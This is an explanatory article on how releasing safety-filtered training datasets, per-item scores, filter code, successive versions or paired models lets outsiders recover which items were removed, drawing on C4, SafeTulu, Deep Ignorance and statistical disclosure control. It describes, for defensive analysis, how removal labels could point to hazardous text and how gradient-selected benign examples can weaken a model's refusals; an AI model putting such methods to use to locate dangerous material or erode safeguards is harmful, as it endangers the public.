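# Publishing safety-filtered datasets without revealing what was removed

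## How does publishing a filtered dataset reveal what was removed?

Before training an AI model, many developers remove harmful or dangerous items from the text, images and other material that make up its training data. This is called safety filtering, and some developers publish the filtered dataset so that others can train on it or study it. The unfiltered version is often public too. Anyone who has both versions can compare them to find the removed items, which include everything the filter judged harmful.

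Models learn from far more text than a person could read. Reflection AI trained Beam, a model that anyone can download, on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Much training text comes from the web, often from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied public web pages since 2007 and gives the copies away. It says its collection has over 300 billion pages. The newest archive, announced in *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), holds 2.2 billion pages from two weeks of crawling.

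Raw web text contains spam, duplicates, pornography, abuse and people's phone numbers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers and data workers clean it by dropping duplicates, trying to balance topics and sources, and filtering out harmful content, private information and dangerous knowledge.

### Why developers filter, and with what

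Training a model to refuse dangerous requests mostly leaves the knowledge in place. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned, anyone can undo the refusals by training the model a little further. It is harder to make a model dangerous this way if it never read the dangerous text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and some without text on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. The team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

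*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect at Anthropic. Filtering lowered the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks data filtering among the most durable defences available, but warns that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it through a search tool. The studies reviewed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggest that filtering works for knowledge of whole fields of science, but much less well for behaviours such as toxicity.

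Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on language models and sorted their filtering methods into eight kinds, some of which select good sources rather than remove bad items. The simplest tool for removing items is a word list. C4, a large text collection from Common Crawl, excludes text that contained any word on a public list of obscenities. Such lists ignore context. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, found that one listed word was common in a set of historical newspapers, where it always referred to female dogs or other animals.

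A trained classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to score how harmful a text is. It handles context better than a word list but takes more computation, so developers often use a word list first to choose which texts the classifier scores. O'Brien and colleagues did this for the data in the last phase of training. The word list alone would have removed 9.36% of those documents, but the classifier cleared nearly half of the ones it flagged, so the filter removed 4.96% of the total.

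For images, a developer can instead use a hash list, which contains digital fingerprints of known illegal files, to find matches without anyone having to view them. The matches are seldom wrong, but this method finds only files that somebody has already identified.

Finally, a developer can exclude a whole category. *MixtureVitae* (2025), an open training dataset, leaves out English Wikipedia's biographies of living people so that models memorise fewer facts about them. Because nobody judged the articles individually, a reader who finds one missing learns only that it belonged to the excluded category.

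### Subtracting one version from the other

Call the data before safety filtering the original dataset, D. What remains afterwards is the filtered dataset, F. The removed set, R, consists of the items in D that are missing from F:

R = D − F

Here is an invented collection of ten short documents. Velthane is an imaginary poison.

| No. | Document | Harmful? | In F? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bus timetable | no | yes |
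| 2 | Recipe for lentil soup | no | yes |
| 3 | Instructions for making velthane | yes | no |
| 4 | News report on a velthane spill | no | no |
| 5 | Football match report | no | yes |
| 6 | Forum post giving a woman's home address | yes | no |
| 7 | Review of a vacuum cleaner | no | yes |
| 8 | Velthane instructions in heavy slang | yes | yes |
| 9 | Kennel club newsletter | no | no |
| 10 | Poem about the sea | no | yes |

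The publisher releases F, which holds documents 1, 2, 5, 7, 8 and 10. An outsider who already has D can compare the two and see that documents 3, 4, 6 and 9 were removed. To do this, the outsider needs a way to match records between the datasets. They can use an identifier, such as a record number or web address, or a fingerprint, which is a short code that a program computes from the content. Identical texts have the same fingerprint, but changing even a comma produces a different one. The outsider does not need the word list or the classifier, or to know how the filter works.

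This is an example of differencing, which means learning protected information by subtracting one release from another. Statistical agencies, which publish overlapping tables about people and firms, have worked on the same problem for decades.

### What leaks is the label

In the example, the outsider gains no new text by subtracting F from D, because all ten documents, including the instructions for velthane, were already public in D. The outsider learns which documents the filter judged harmful. This removal label adds little in a collection of ten documents, which anyone can read, but in a collection of billions it spares the outsider a search that few people could carry out. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on 198,184 documents, then ran the filter on 80 high-end processors for about a day and a half.

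The content does matter in one situation, when a web page has gone offline since the crawl. D may then hold one of the last copies, and R points to something that is no longer easy to find elsewhere.

How much a removal label reveals depends on the filter's precision and recall. Precision is the share of removed items that are harmful. The filter above removed four documents, two of them harmful (3 and 6), so its precision is 2/4. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter removes. D contained three harmful documents and the filter removed two, so its recall is 2/3. Someone looking for harmful text will find it more easily in R, where half the documents are harmful, than in D, where three in ten are. The difference is small because harmful documents are common in this toy collection. They are rare in a web crawl, so searching only the removed documents saves much more work there.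 A search of R also misses document 8, a harmful document that the filter did not remove.

A stricter filter removes more harmful items but also more harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether larger models, which can learn more from fewer examples, will need even more extensive filtering. If they do, removed sets will grow, and a "removed" label on any one item will probably be weaker evidence that the item is harmful.

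Both measures also assume that someone has settled what counts as harmful. Bengio and colleagues point out that harmfulness depends on context. The same paragraph on a pathogen may belong in a nursing textbook or in a weapons manual. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) analyzed web datasets and found that keyword filters often remove valuable context, and that current practice fails to separate harmful intent from educational or critical discussion of the same subject.

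### Why the original stays within reach

A publisher who foresaw the subtraction might want to take D offline. Usually D belongs to somebody else.

In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2025), explained that staff cannot edit the archives after publication "without breaking their integrity" because the file format is immutable. When a newspaper asks for removal, the foundation leaves its pages out of later crawls and blocks them in the public search tools. Skrenta was responding to an article in The Atlantic that accused the foundation of lying to publishers, which Skrenta denies. According to PPC Land, the magazine's reporter found no content file in the archives that appeared to have changed since 2016. Press Gazette reported the magazine's finding that New York Times articles were still available after Common Crawl had agreed to remove them. A research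 group that finds a dangerous page in D is therefore unlikely to get it removed, since even large newspapers with lawyers cannot get their own pages taken out.

In other cases the publisher released the original too. Stranisci and Hardmeier note that C4 came out in both filtered and unfiltered versions, which at the time was a mark of openness. Sometimes a publisher filters a dataset only after releasing it, when other people already have copies. The German non-profit LAION, for example, released a filtered version of its collection of image links after researchers found illegal material in the original. A hosting site can delete its own copy, which stops casual users, but it can't delete copies that others have stored or uploaded elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues make this point about model weights, and it applies to datasets as well.

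### What blurs the subtraction

In the example, the difference between the original and published datasets contained only what the safety filter removed, because no other step changed the data. Real pipelines run other steps in the same pass, and each one adds items to the difference that no safety filter flagged.

Quality filters, which discard text that doesn't resemble good writing, whatever its subject, probably remove the most text. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters over samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. The two quality filters removed between 11% and 45% of mentions, depending on the group of people, while the three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1%. If a developer ran one of each and published only the end result, the toxicity classifier's removals would be a small fraction of the missing pages, most of which would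 be dull or badly written.

Deduplication has a similar effect, since a document can be missing from F only because another copy was kept. Reformatting can also make a page that was kept look removed. *MixtureVitae* strips repeated headers and footers from web pages, which changes their fingerprints. Someone matching by fingerprint would then wrongly count those pages as removed, although matching by web address would still work.

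An outsider also needs the exact dataset that was filtered. Common Crawl compared its monthly archives up to late 2024 and found that the overlap in identical content between them was about the size of the estimation error, roughly 1%. If an outsider subtracts the filtered dataset from the wrong month's archive, nearly everything will look removed.

Adding replacement documents to the filtered dataset F hides how many documents were removed, but not which ones, because the removed documents are still missing from F. Developers who run experiments often add replacements so that the filtered and unfiltered versions are the same size. Chen and colleagues did this by drawing their filtered dataset from a larger pool. An outsider who compares F with that larger pool has more trouble identifying what was filtered out, since some harmless documents are missing only because the developer had no room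 for them.

A filter can also remove part of a document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explores removing individual tokens. Comparing the original and filtered versions could then reveal the exact passage that was removed, not just the document that contained it.

Large image datasets often consist of web addresses and captions, while the pictures stay on other people's servers. The removed set is then a list of addresses, some of which no longer work.

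All this noise comes from other changes to the data. If a publisher releases one version just before the safety filter and another just after it, with nothing else changed, the noise disappears. Subtracting the second version from the first then gives exactly what the filter removed, as in the ten-document example.

### Four kinds of removed material

The harm a malicious person could do with the removed data depends heavily on what it contains, and four kinds of material come up repeatedly.

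Illegal images are mainly child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Possessing them is a crime in most countries, and even a list of their addresses may lead someone to them. Hash lists make it possible to label these images with near certainty.

Hazardous technical text covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and closely related science. Much of it is lawful, and some is ordinary published research. The filter's sorting matters more than any single document because it gathers scattered material in one place.

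Hateful or sexual text is so plentiful that few people would need a removed set to find it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* puts explicit pornography at 78% of the toxic content in Common Crawl. The usual worry about filtering this material is that the filter removes the wrong things, such as text by or about minorities.

Exposing personal information, such as home addresses, phone numbers and medical details, harms the person it describes. If a published dataset labels the items that contain this information, a stalker or fraudster can use the labels to find it. Developers sometimes blank out the personal details and keep the rest of the document, but anyone who has both versions can compare them to see what was removed.

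Outsiders have good reason to want to see all of this. Filters make mistakes, as the dogs in the old newspapers show, and those mistakes are hard to spot without seeing what was removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most developers now disclose neither the scripts nor the results of their filtering, and some reports describe it in a couple of sentences. There is also a case for more sharing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats common filters for CSAM and bioweapon protocols as a mutual interest, because no developer gains from having such content in its data. Yet O'Brien and colleagues, who published their code and models, withheld their dataset of filtered pretraining data as a precaution. A researcher who has both D and F can discover that the filter removed a kennel club newsletter, but anyone with the same two files can also find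 the instructions for velthane.

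## Which published files and models give the removed items away?

Anyone with both the original dataset and the filtered one can compare them to find the removed items. A publisher who withholds one of these files can still reveal the same information by releasing a score for every document or the filter program itself. Even a pair of trained models carries traces of the data used to train only one of them. These releases differ considerably in how much work an outsider has to do and how sure the outsider can be about any one document.

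### Both versions side by side

C4, the web collection filtered with the obscenity word list, is the clearest case. The documentation for Oumi, an open-source toolkit for training models, lists five variants of it. Of these, "en.noclean" is uncleaned English web text, "en.noblocklist" was cleaned but not filtered with the word list, and "en" was both cleaned and filtered. Anyone can download the files from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research lab in Seattle.

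"en.noblocklist" and "en" differ only in whether the word list was applied, so quality filters and other steps don't obscure the comparison as they do in most other cases. The difference consists of pages that contain at least one listed word. If deduplication runs after the word list filter, however, some other pages can differ too. Suppose two pages share a paragraph and the first also contains a listed word. Without the filter, deduplication may keep the paragraph on the first page and cut it from the second. With the filter, the first page is already gone, so the second page keeps the paragraph and differs between the two versions even though it wasn't filtered out.

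An outsider gains almost nothing from comparing the two versions of C4. The word list is public, so anyone with the unfiltered version can search for the words and find the same pages. The list also ignores context, so a page's removal is a crude label. Researchers have mostly compared the versions to check whose writing the list removed. Comparing two datasets separated by a good classifier would be more revealing, because it would expose thousands or millions of judgements that take a lot of work to reproduce.

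Documents that appear in the filtered dataset but not in the original are replacements, and how the publisher chose them can also hint at what was removed. In one experiment, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with ones that their word list had flagged but their classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of scientific text about the same. If they had published that dataset, the additions would have formed a list of documents that were almost removed.

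### Scores and tags

Some publishers remove nothing. They attach a score or a tag to every item and let users decide where to cut. This reveals more than removal does, as invented scores for some of the ten documents from the velthane example show:

| No. | Document | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Instructions for making velthane | 0.97 |
| 6 | Forum post giving a woman's home address | 0.88 |
| 4 | News report on a velthane spill | 0.71 |
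| 9 | Kennel club newsletter | 0.55 |
| 8 | Velthane instructions in heavy slang | 0.48 |
| 7 | Review of a vacuum cleaner | 0.06 |

A publisher who cuts at 0.5 gets the same filtered dataset as before. But an outsider with the scores can also see that document 8, one of the two sets of instructions in the collection, was nearly removed. Subtraction did not reveal that document. The scores also rank document 3 highest, so an outsider with limited time knows where to begin.

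SafeTulu, released in October 2026, is a dataset of roughly this kind. It is based on a collection of 939,343 examples, mostly prompts with answers, which *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) published along with code and models. Developers use such examples for fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to follow instructions. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even if none of the examples looks harmful, and in that case a text-based filter will find nothing to remove.

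Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, therefore set the wording aside and measured what each example would do to a model. For every example they computed a gradient, which is the direction in which training on that example would shift the model's internal numbers. They did the same for 43,469 unsafe answers from another public dataset, SafeRLHF. If g(x) is the gradient of a Tülu 3 example and g(u) the gradient of an unsafe answer, their similarity is in essence the inner product

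s(x, u) = g(x) · g(u)

which is large when both would push the model the same way. To save computation, the team compressed the gradients and compared each example with clusters of unsafe answers. They then removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores, about 188,000 in all.

The filter seems to work. One test used an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. The attack succeeded 47.7% of the time against a small Qwen model fine-tuned on all of Tülu 3, and 37.0% of the time against the same model fine-tuned on SafeTulu. When the team instead removed the 20% of the data that another language model had judged least safe, the attack succeeded 47.3% of the time.

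Most of the removed examples look harmless. In one, a user types "hi" and the model offers to help. Others include a failed attempt to load a Python library and an arithmetic problem about a girl who planted a cherry tree. The filter removed a larger share, about 40%, of the subsets built around attempts to trick models, but many of those examples end in a refusal. In one, the user makes a request about illegal pornography and the model apologizes and declines.

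Subtracting SafeTulu from Tülu 3 is therefore a poor way to find dangerous text. It is easier to imagine someone using innocent-looking examples to weaken a model's safeguards. Reddy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 such examples, chosen by a related gradient method, raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. A list of such examples might help someone weaken a commercial model whose provider accepts customers' training data but screens it for harmful content. The list adds little for a model with public weights, because nobody screens the data and openly harmful text would work.

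The release also includes a web tool that lets users choose what share to remove, such as 10%, or filter only certain subsets, and then download the result. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a team building a medical assistant could remove only the examples whose nearest unsafe answer falls under SafeRLHF's "Endangering Public Health" category. Doing this requires knowing each example's nearest unsafe answer, so the downloadable data appear to include that information. If so, a user can learn what kind of harm an example resembles as well as whether the filter removed it.

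An adjustable cut-off reveals roughly how the items rank, even if the publisher keeps the scores private. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 items and users can move the cut-off in steps of 1%. The version with 10% removed lacks 100 items, and the version with 11% removed lacks 110. The ten items missing only from the second version must rank 101st to 110th. Someone who compares the versions at every step can sort the whole dataset into 100 bands of ten.

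Publishing a few datasets filtered at different strictness would do the same thing more coarsely. O'Brien and colleagues tried filters of several strengths on the same 410 million documents. The strictest removed about 34.5 million (8.42%) and the mildest about 3.9 million (0.94%). They did not publish the resulting datasets. If they had, the 3.9 million documents missing from both would have been a much better place to look for hazardous text than those missing from only the stricter one.

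### The filter itself

Researchers like to publish their code so that others can repeat their work. But releasing a complete filter also lets anyone run it on the original dataset and recreate the removal labels, even without the filtered dataset or the scores. These labels should match the publisher's almost exactly, though differences in software or hardware may change the result for a few borderline documents.

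A filter can also find hazardous text in data its maker never processed, such as next month's crawl. Comparing a dataset's filtered and unfiltered versions only identifies what was removed from that one snapshot. A good filter may therefore be more sensitive to release than any single set of items it removes.

littlelearner-ll's *LittleCurriculum Filter*, which an account on the sharing site Hugging Face put online, shows how little a complete release needs to contain. It selects text at the reading level of American children from kindergarten to fifth grade. The download consists of data on the age at which people learn each word, a table of words associated with harder material, and two trained classifiers. Altogether it takes up less than 400 megabytes, and a single command turns a file of documents into a file of those that pass. The removed set is text too difficult for a ten-year-old,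 so nobody needs protecting from it. But the larger of its two classifiers uses ModernBERT, a compact language model, and O'Brien and colleagues built their biology classifier on ModernBERT too. A filter for weapons text could be about as small and as easy to run.

Publishing only part of a filter identifies the removed items less precisely. O'Brien and colleagues tested their word list on its own, using a set of documents of which roughly 36% dealt with the target subject. The list's recall was 98%, but its precision was only 44%. The test was hard because much of the harmless material was ordinary biology that shares its vocabulary with the target. Still, the result suggests that an outsider who had the list but not the classifier would find nearly everything the full filter would remove, mixed with a great deal of normal science.

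Filtering code published without the trained weights reveals even less. It shows how the stages fit together, but a classifier's decisions depend on its weights, so an outsider would have to collect labelled examples and train a new one. The new classifier would agree with the original on obvious documents and differ on doubtful ones. That makes it a poor tool for auditing the original filter, but it might still be good enough for finding hazardous text.

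### One version after another

New versions of a dataset often leave out material that people have asked to have removed. Anyone who kept the previous version can compare the two and see who asked. LAION's re-release without illegal images reveals what was removed in the same way. But most removal requests have nothing to do with danger, and for those the comparison exposes a person's wish for privacy or control.

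The Stack is a collection of source code that the BigCode project gathered from public GitHub repositories to train models that write code. Programmers can check whether their code is included and ask BigCode to remove it from later versions. Each repository's name includes its owner's username, so anyone who compares an older version with a newer one can see which repositories are missing and who owned them. Some will be missing for other reasons, such as a corrected licence, and the comparison alone can't distinguish these from the opt-outs. BigCode's terms require users to move to the latest version, and most probably do, but some old copies will survive.

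Common Crawl's later archives leave out newspapers that have objected, so an outsider can easily spot a large newspaper whose pages fall from thousands to none. But the outsider can't tell whether the newspaper wrote to the Common Crawl Foundation or blocked the crawler from its site. A single missing article isn't evidence of an objection, because the monthly archives overlap so little.

Deletion requests from private individuals need more care. Suppose the woman whose address appears in document 6 asks a publisher to delete that forum post. The post was one among billions, but deleting it makes it one of the few items missing from the new version, so a stalker with both versions has a much shorter list to read. If the publisher issues a new version after every request, the list contains only her post, and the release date shows roughly when she complained. Handling requests in batches hides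 that date and lengthens the list, but the list still includes her post.

Hugging Face and GitHub use version control, which keeps earlier versions of a file after the owner replaces it. Unless the publisher also erases that history, visitors can download the version from before the items were removed.

### Two models in place of two datasets

A developer might publish no data and release only two models, one trained on the original dataset and the other on the filtered one. Researchers want such pairs so they can see what filtering does to a model, but the pair also contains some information about the removed set.

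The simplest possible "model" makes the reason clear. Suppose it is just the average height of ten people, 170 cm. One person leaves, and the average of the remaining nine is 169 cm. The height of the person who left is then

10 × 170 − 9 × 169 = 179 cm

Together, the two averages reveal one person's exact height, which neither reveals alone. If four people leave instead and the remaining six average 165 cm, the same subtraction shows that the four heights total 710 cm. That gives their average, 177.5 cm, but not their individual heights.

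Privacy researchers encountered this problem in machine unlearning, the removal of particular records' influence from a trained model, usually because someone has asked for deletion. In 2021 Min Chen and co-workers showed that someone who can query a model before and after a deletion can often tell whether a given record was the deleted one. Comparing the two models often worked better than examining the original model alone. In 2024 Martin Bertran and co-workers reconstructed a deleted record almost perfectly from simple models such as linear regression. These results mostly concern small models and deletions of one or a few records.

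For language models, the natural measure is loss, which is low when a model predicts a text well. Call the loss on document x of the model trained on the original dataset L_D(x), and that of the model trained on the filtered dataset L_F(x). The quantity of interest is

Δ(x) = L_F(x) − L_D(x)

A large positive Δ means the filtered model predicts the text noticeably worse. The filter may have removed x, or it may have removed many documents on the same subject. In the second case, Δ will be large even for a document that was in neither dataset. The comparison is therefore much better at detecting a removed subject than a removed document.

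The models from *Deep Ignorance* suit this kind of comparison unusually well. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, lists 18 models in the notes to *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the baseline. The other 17 had filtered data, other safeguards or both, but the training settings were otherwise identical. Most of the models come with snapshots from different points in training, and EleutherAI encourages researchers to compare the models.

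An outsider who knew nothing about the project could quickly tell from the models' test scores that the filter had targeted biology, though EleutherAI had already announced this. One test used biology questions as a stand-in for bioweapons knowledge, in a format where the model doesn't see the answer choices together. The baseline scored 36.3% on it and the most strictly filtered model scored 24.4%, about what guessing would give. Their average scores on general tests were nearly the same, at 56.1% and 55.5%.

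Identifying individual removed documents would be far harder. The strictest filter removed tens of millions of them, so the difference between the models mostly reflects their combined effect. Training used most documents about once, so each left only a faint trace. The filtered models were also trained a second time on some of the remaining documents to make up the volume, so harmless text affects the comparison too.

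File comparison is better than Δ(x) in nearly every respect. It gives a definite answer for every document, while Δ(x) gives an uncertain answer about a text that the outsider must already have. It also takes far less computation. By the rule of thumb that O'Brien and colleagues use to estimate computation, running two of their models over the entire original dataset would take more than fifty times as much as they used to build and apply their filter. Paired models matter mainly when both datasets are private and the developer assumes that nothing about them can leak. They are a greater concern for a hospital that retrains a small model after deleting one patient's record than for a laboratory that removes millions of web pages.

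### What the *Deep Ignorance* team released

EleutherAI ran the project with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The team had to decide separately about each of the objects described so far. O'Brien and colleagues published both unfiltered datasets in full, one with about 410 million documents for the main phase of training and one with about 89 million for the final phase. They also published the models for each filter setting, and their paper links to the filtering code.

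In the paper's statement on risks, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that "in an abundance of caution" they would withhold one thing, "our dataset of filtered pretraining data". This could mean the documents that survived the filter or the ones it removed. The ambiguity doesn't affect what an outsider could learn, because the original dataset is public and subtracting either set from it gives the other.

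The rest of the statement explains why the team thought the project was low-risk overall. They used only existing datasets about biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge, they introduced no new attacks, and their models were weaker than comparable open ones. In a blog post, O'Brien and colleagues said they could be fairly open about their data and results because the filtered knowledge was "not unsafe in itself". It is a little odd, then, that they withheld anything. Perhaps they were less sure about what a filter might find in 500 million real documents than about the research papers they had used to design it.

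How well the decision protects the removed items depends on which parts of the filter are public. The project's Hugging Face collection leaves out the full 6,178-term word list and the trained classifier. The paper describes how the team made both and prints a small sample of the terms. The labelled papers used to make them come from the WMDP benchmark, whose makers ask people to register before downloading that part. An outsider with the original datasets and the code would therefore still have to rebuild the word list and classifier.

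Withholding the filtered dataset stops casual or curious people but does little against a well-equipped laboratory, which could probably build its own filter without help from the paper. An undergraduate who had the dataset could find the removed documents by matching two files, whereas an outsider without it needs some skill in machine learning, labelled examples and a fair number of processors.

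Honest users face the same obstacle. A university group that wants to train its own model on the filtered data has to rebuild the filter first, and will end up with a slightly different dataset. Withholding the unfiltered datasets instead would have changed little, because the larger one is a cleaned-up copy of DCLM, a web collection that other people had already published. It would have made a clean subtraction less convenient, because that requires the exact original, which EleutherAI's files supply.

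The decision should also be judged by its consequences for a more dangerous subject. Here the team chose to over-filter, so the removed set is large and much of it is ordinary biology. Most of its documents would be of little use to someone planning an attack. If a later project used a narrow, accurate filter for hazardous text, and released the code and the original dataset but withheld the filtered one, safety would depend much more on the classifier being unavailable.

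### The cases compared

| Case | Original dataset | Filtered dataset | Other objects released | What an outsider can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Public | Public | The word list | Which pages contain a listed word, almost exactly |
| SafeTulu | Public, as Tülu 3 | Public | A tool for choosing other cut-offs, and apparently the nearest unsafe answer for each example | Which examples were removed, their approximate rank and the kind of harm they resemble |
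| LittleCurriculum Filter | Any text the user supplies | The user produces it | The complete filter | Labels for any collection, almost exactly |
| The Stack | Older versions, in the hands of people who kept them | The latest version | None needed | Which repositories disappeared, though not always why |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Public | Withheld | Filtering code and paired models, but no trained classifier in the collection | The subject of the removed set from the models, and approximate labels after rebuilding the filter |

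## What do statistical agencies know about publishing two versions of the same data?

Statistical agencies collect confidential answers from people and firms, then publish thousands of overlapping tables based on those answers. Since the 1970s they have studied methods for doing this without revealing anything about a particular person or firm, which statisticians call statistical disclosure control (SDC). Differencing is one of the oldest threats they deal with. Much, but not all, of what they have learned applies to filtered datasets.

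### Two tables that differ by one child

The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), written for British officials who produce statistics, warns about tables with slightly different age bands. One table might group children as 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and another as 0 to 5 and 6 to 10. Suppose the two tables give these figures for an invented village:

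| Age group | Children | Children with a disability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 48 | 6 |
| 0 to 5 | 49 | 7 |

Subtracting the first row from the second shows that the village has one five-year-old, who has a disability. Neither row reveals this by itself, because no figure describes fewer than six children. Any neighbour who knows the child can do the subtraction and learn about the disability. The agency can prevent this by using the same age bands and area boundaries in every table.

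Two tables can also differ because one covers only part of the population in the other. Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, gives an example with residents and homeowners. These are the figures for rural areas, with the difference added:

| Age | Residents | Homeowners | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–54 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 55–59 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| 60–64 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
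| 65+ | 14 | 11 | 3 |

The agency never published a table of people who don't own their homes, but anyone can calculate it by subtracting the homeowners from the residents. This is the same subtraction as R = D − F. The residents correspond to the original dataset (D), the homeowners to the filtered one (F), and the people who don't own their homes to the removed set (R).

### Hiding one figure means hiding others

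When a figure would reveal too much, an agency can leave it blank, which statisticians call suppression. One blank is rarely enough, because tables come with totals. Cox (2009), in *Vulnerability of Complementary Cell Suppression to Intruder Attack*, explains this with a table of four numbers. Think of them as sales, in millions, of two industries in two towns:

| | Northtown | Southtown | Total |
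|---|---|---|---|
| Bakeries | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Breweries | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 17 | 13 | 30 |

Suppose one large firm makes nearly all the bakery sales in Northtown, so the agency withholds the sales figure, 10. A reader can recover it by subtracting the other figure in the row, 5, from the row total, 15. The agency therefore has to withhold harmless figures as well, which is called secondary suppression. *Statistical Disclosure Limitation* (Shlomo, 2018) explains that the withheld figures in a table like this one must at least form the corners of a rectangle, so the agency has to withhold all four numbers.

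Readers can still narrow the figure down. Bakery sales in Northtown can't exceed 15, the total for all bakeries. They also can't be below 2, because breweries sold 15 in total and so account for at most 15 of Northtown's 17. A range of 2 to 15 is wide enough for most purposes. The same four blanks would protect the bakery less well if the breweries in Southtown had sold 1 instead of 8. The breweries' total would then be 8, and the range for bakery sales in Northtown would shrink to between 9 and 15. That wouldn't be enough if the agency wanted to rule out any estimate within 2 of the true figure, because the lower limit of 9 is only 1 below the true figure of 10.

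Larger tables are harder to check by eye. In another of Cox's examples, every row and column with a blank has at least two:

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ? | ? | ? | 9 | 20 |
| Row 2 | 6 | ? | ? | 6 | 20 |
| Row 3 | ? | 5 | 5 | ? | 15 |
| Row 4 | ? | 5 | 6 | ? | 25 |
| Total | 18 | 21 | 18 | 23 | 80 |

The blanks in rows 1 and 2 add up to 11 + 8 = 19. The blanks in columns B and C add up to 11 + 7 = 18. Both sums include the same four cells, but the first also includes the top left cell, so that cell must be 1 and probably describes a single person.

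A computer can find such gaps by calculating the highest and lowest value each blank could take. But Cox found that many organisations still chose their blanks by hand, or with software that imitated the manual method. Specialist programs such as τ-ARGUS now choose them properly, and Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues describe how in the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (2024).

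Secondary suppression can make a table safe but leave readers with very little information. In companion guidance on administrative records, the Government Analysis Function works through a table of benefit claims with twelve figures. Six are too small to publish, and protecting them means hiding three more. Suppression also protects a figure only within its own table or set of linked tables, so it doesn't stop someone from recovering the figure by subtracting a different table that the agency published last year.

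### Why a stricter rule can expose more

Agencies usually decide what to withhold by setting a threshold, the smallest number of people a published figure may describe. Three is the lowest threshold with a clear justification. If a figure describes two people, each can subtract their own contribution and learn about the other, but if it describes three, nobody can do this without help.

Many agencies choose a higher number to guard against differencing. Secure research facilities in the British public sector use numbers from three to thirty, and Ritchie found no statistical argument for ten, the most popular choice. The Office for National Statistics adopted ten for its research laboratory in 2003 because one researcher already used it and others in the laboratory found it acceptable.

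A higher threshold can even make matters worse. Suppose an agency publishes the number of residents in each age group, split into urban and rural, and then a second table on education. It withholds any figure below five and adjusts the totals to match:

| Age | Residents (first table) | No degree | Degree | Total in second table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–54 | 32 | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| 55–59 | 36 | 29 | 7 | 36 |
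| 60–64 | 40 | 36 | withheld | 36 |
| 65+ | 42 | 39 | withheld | 39 |

At the threshold the agency used, which was between three and fifteen, comparing the totals reveals the withheld figures, 4 and 3. With a threshold of three, the agency would have published both figures, so there would have been nothing to reveal. With a threshold of fifteen, it would also have withheld the rural figures in the first table. The totals there would then have changed, and the comparison would no longer work.

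Ritchie simulated this situation thousands of times. With 500 people in the data, every withheld figure stayed hidden in 22% of runs at a threshold of three, 11% at ten and 42% at thirty. With 5,000 people, every withheld figure stayed hidden in all runs at a threshold of three, almost all at ten and half at thirty. However, a higher threshold always protected ones and twos better. Whether raising it helps therefore depends on whether the agency wants to protect only those very small numbers or everything it has withheld.

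No agency can rule out differencing. For any table, some other table exists that would isolate one person when subtracted from it, and nobody knows every table that will ever be published. Ritchie distinguishes two policies for handling this risk. Under strong differencing, the agency makes sure there is no reasonable chance of subtracting its published tables from one another, so the first table it publishes limits all later ones. Under weak differencing, the agency accepts some chance of exposure and weighs it against what the public would lose if the table were withheld.

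A strong policy would forbid publishing a safety-filtered copy of a public web crawl, because the crawl is already out and the difference between the two is what the publisher wants to protect. Anyone who publishes such a copy is following a weak policy, knowingly or not, and needs to estimate how much harm the difference could do and how much good the release would do.

### Records that come out again after deletions

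Agencies and hospitals also publish individual records, usually after removing names and making details such as age and postcode less precise. Each patient then shares those details with at least one other, so someone who knows a patient's age and postcode can't tell which diagnosis is that patient's.

In *m-Invariance*, Xiao and Tao (2007) showed how this protection can fail when a hospital publishes updated records. In their example, a patient named Bob appears in two releases. In the first, his group contains one case of dyspepsia (indigestion) and one of bronchitis. In the second, it contains dyspepsia and gastritis. Someone who knows that Bob is in both groups can conclude that he has dyspepsia, because it is the only illness common to both.

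Better grouping wouldn't have helped, because the second release would still have contained no bronchitis. Alice was the only patient who had it, and the hospital had deleted her record because it was more than six months old. Readers could therefore rule that illness out for Bob. Xiao and Tao use the term "critical absence" for this problem, where deleting one person's record reveals something about another person who is still in the data.

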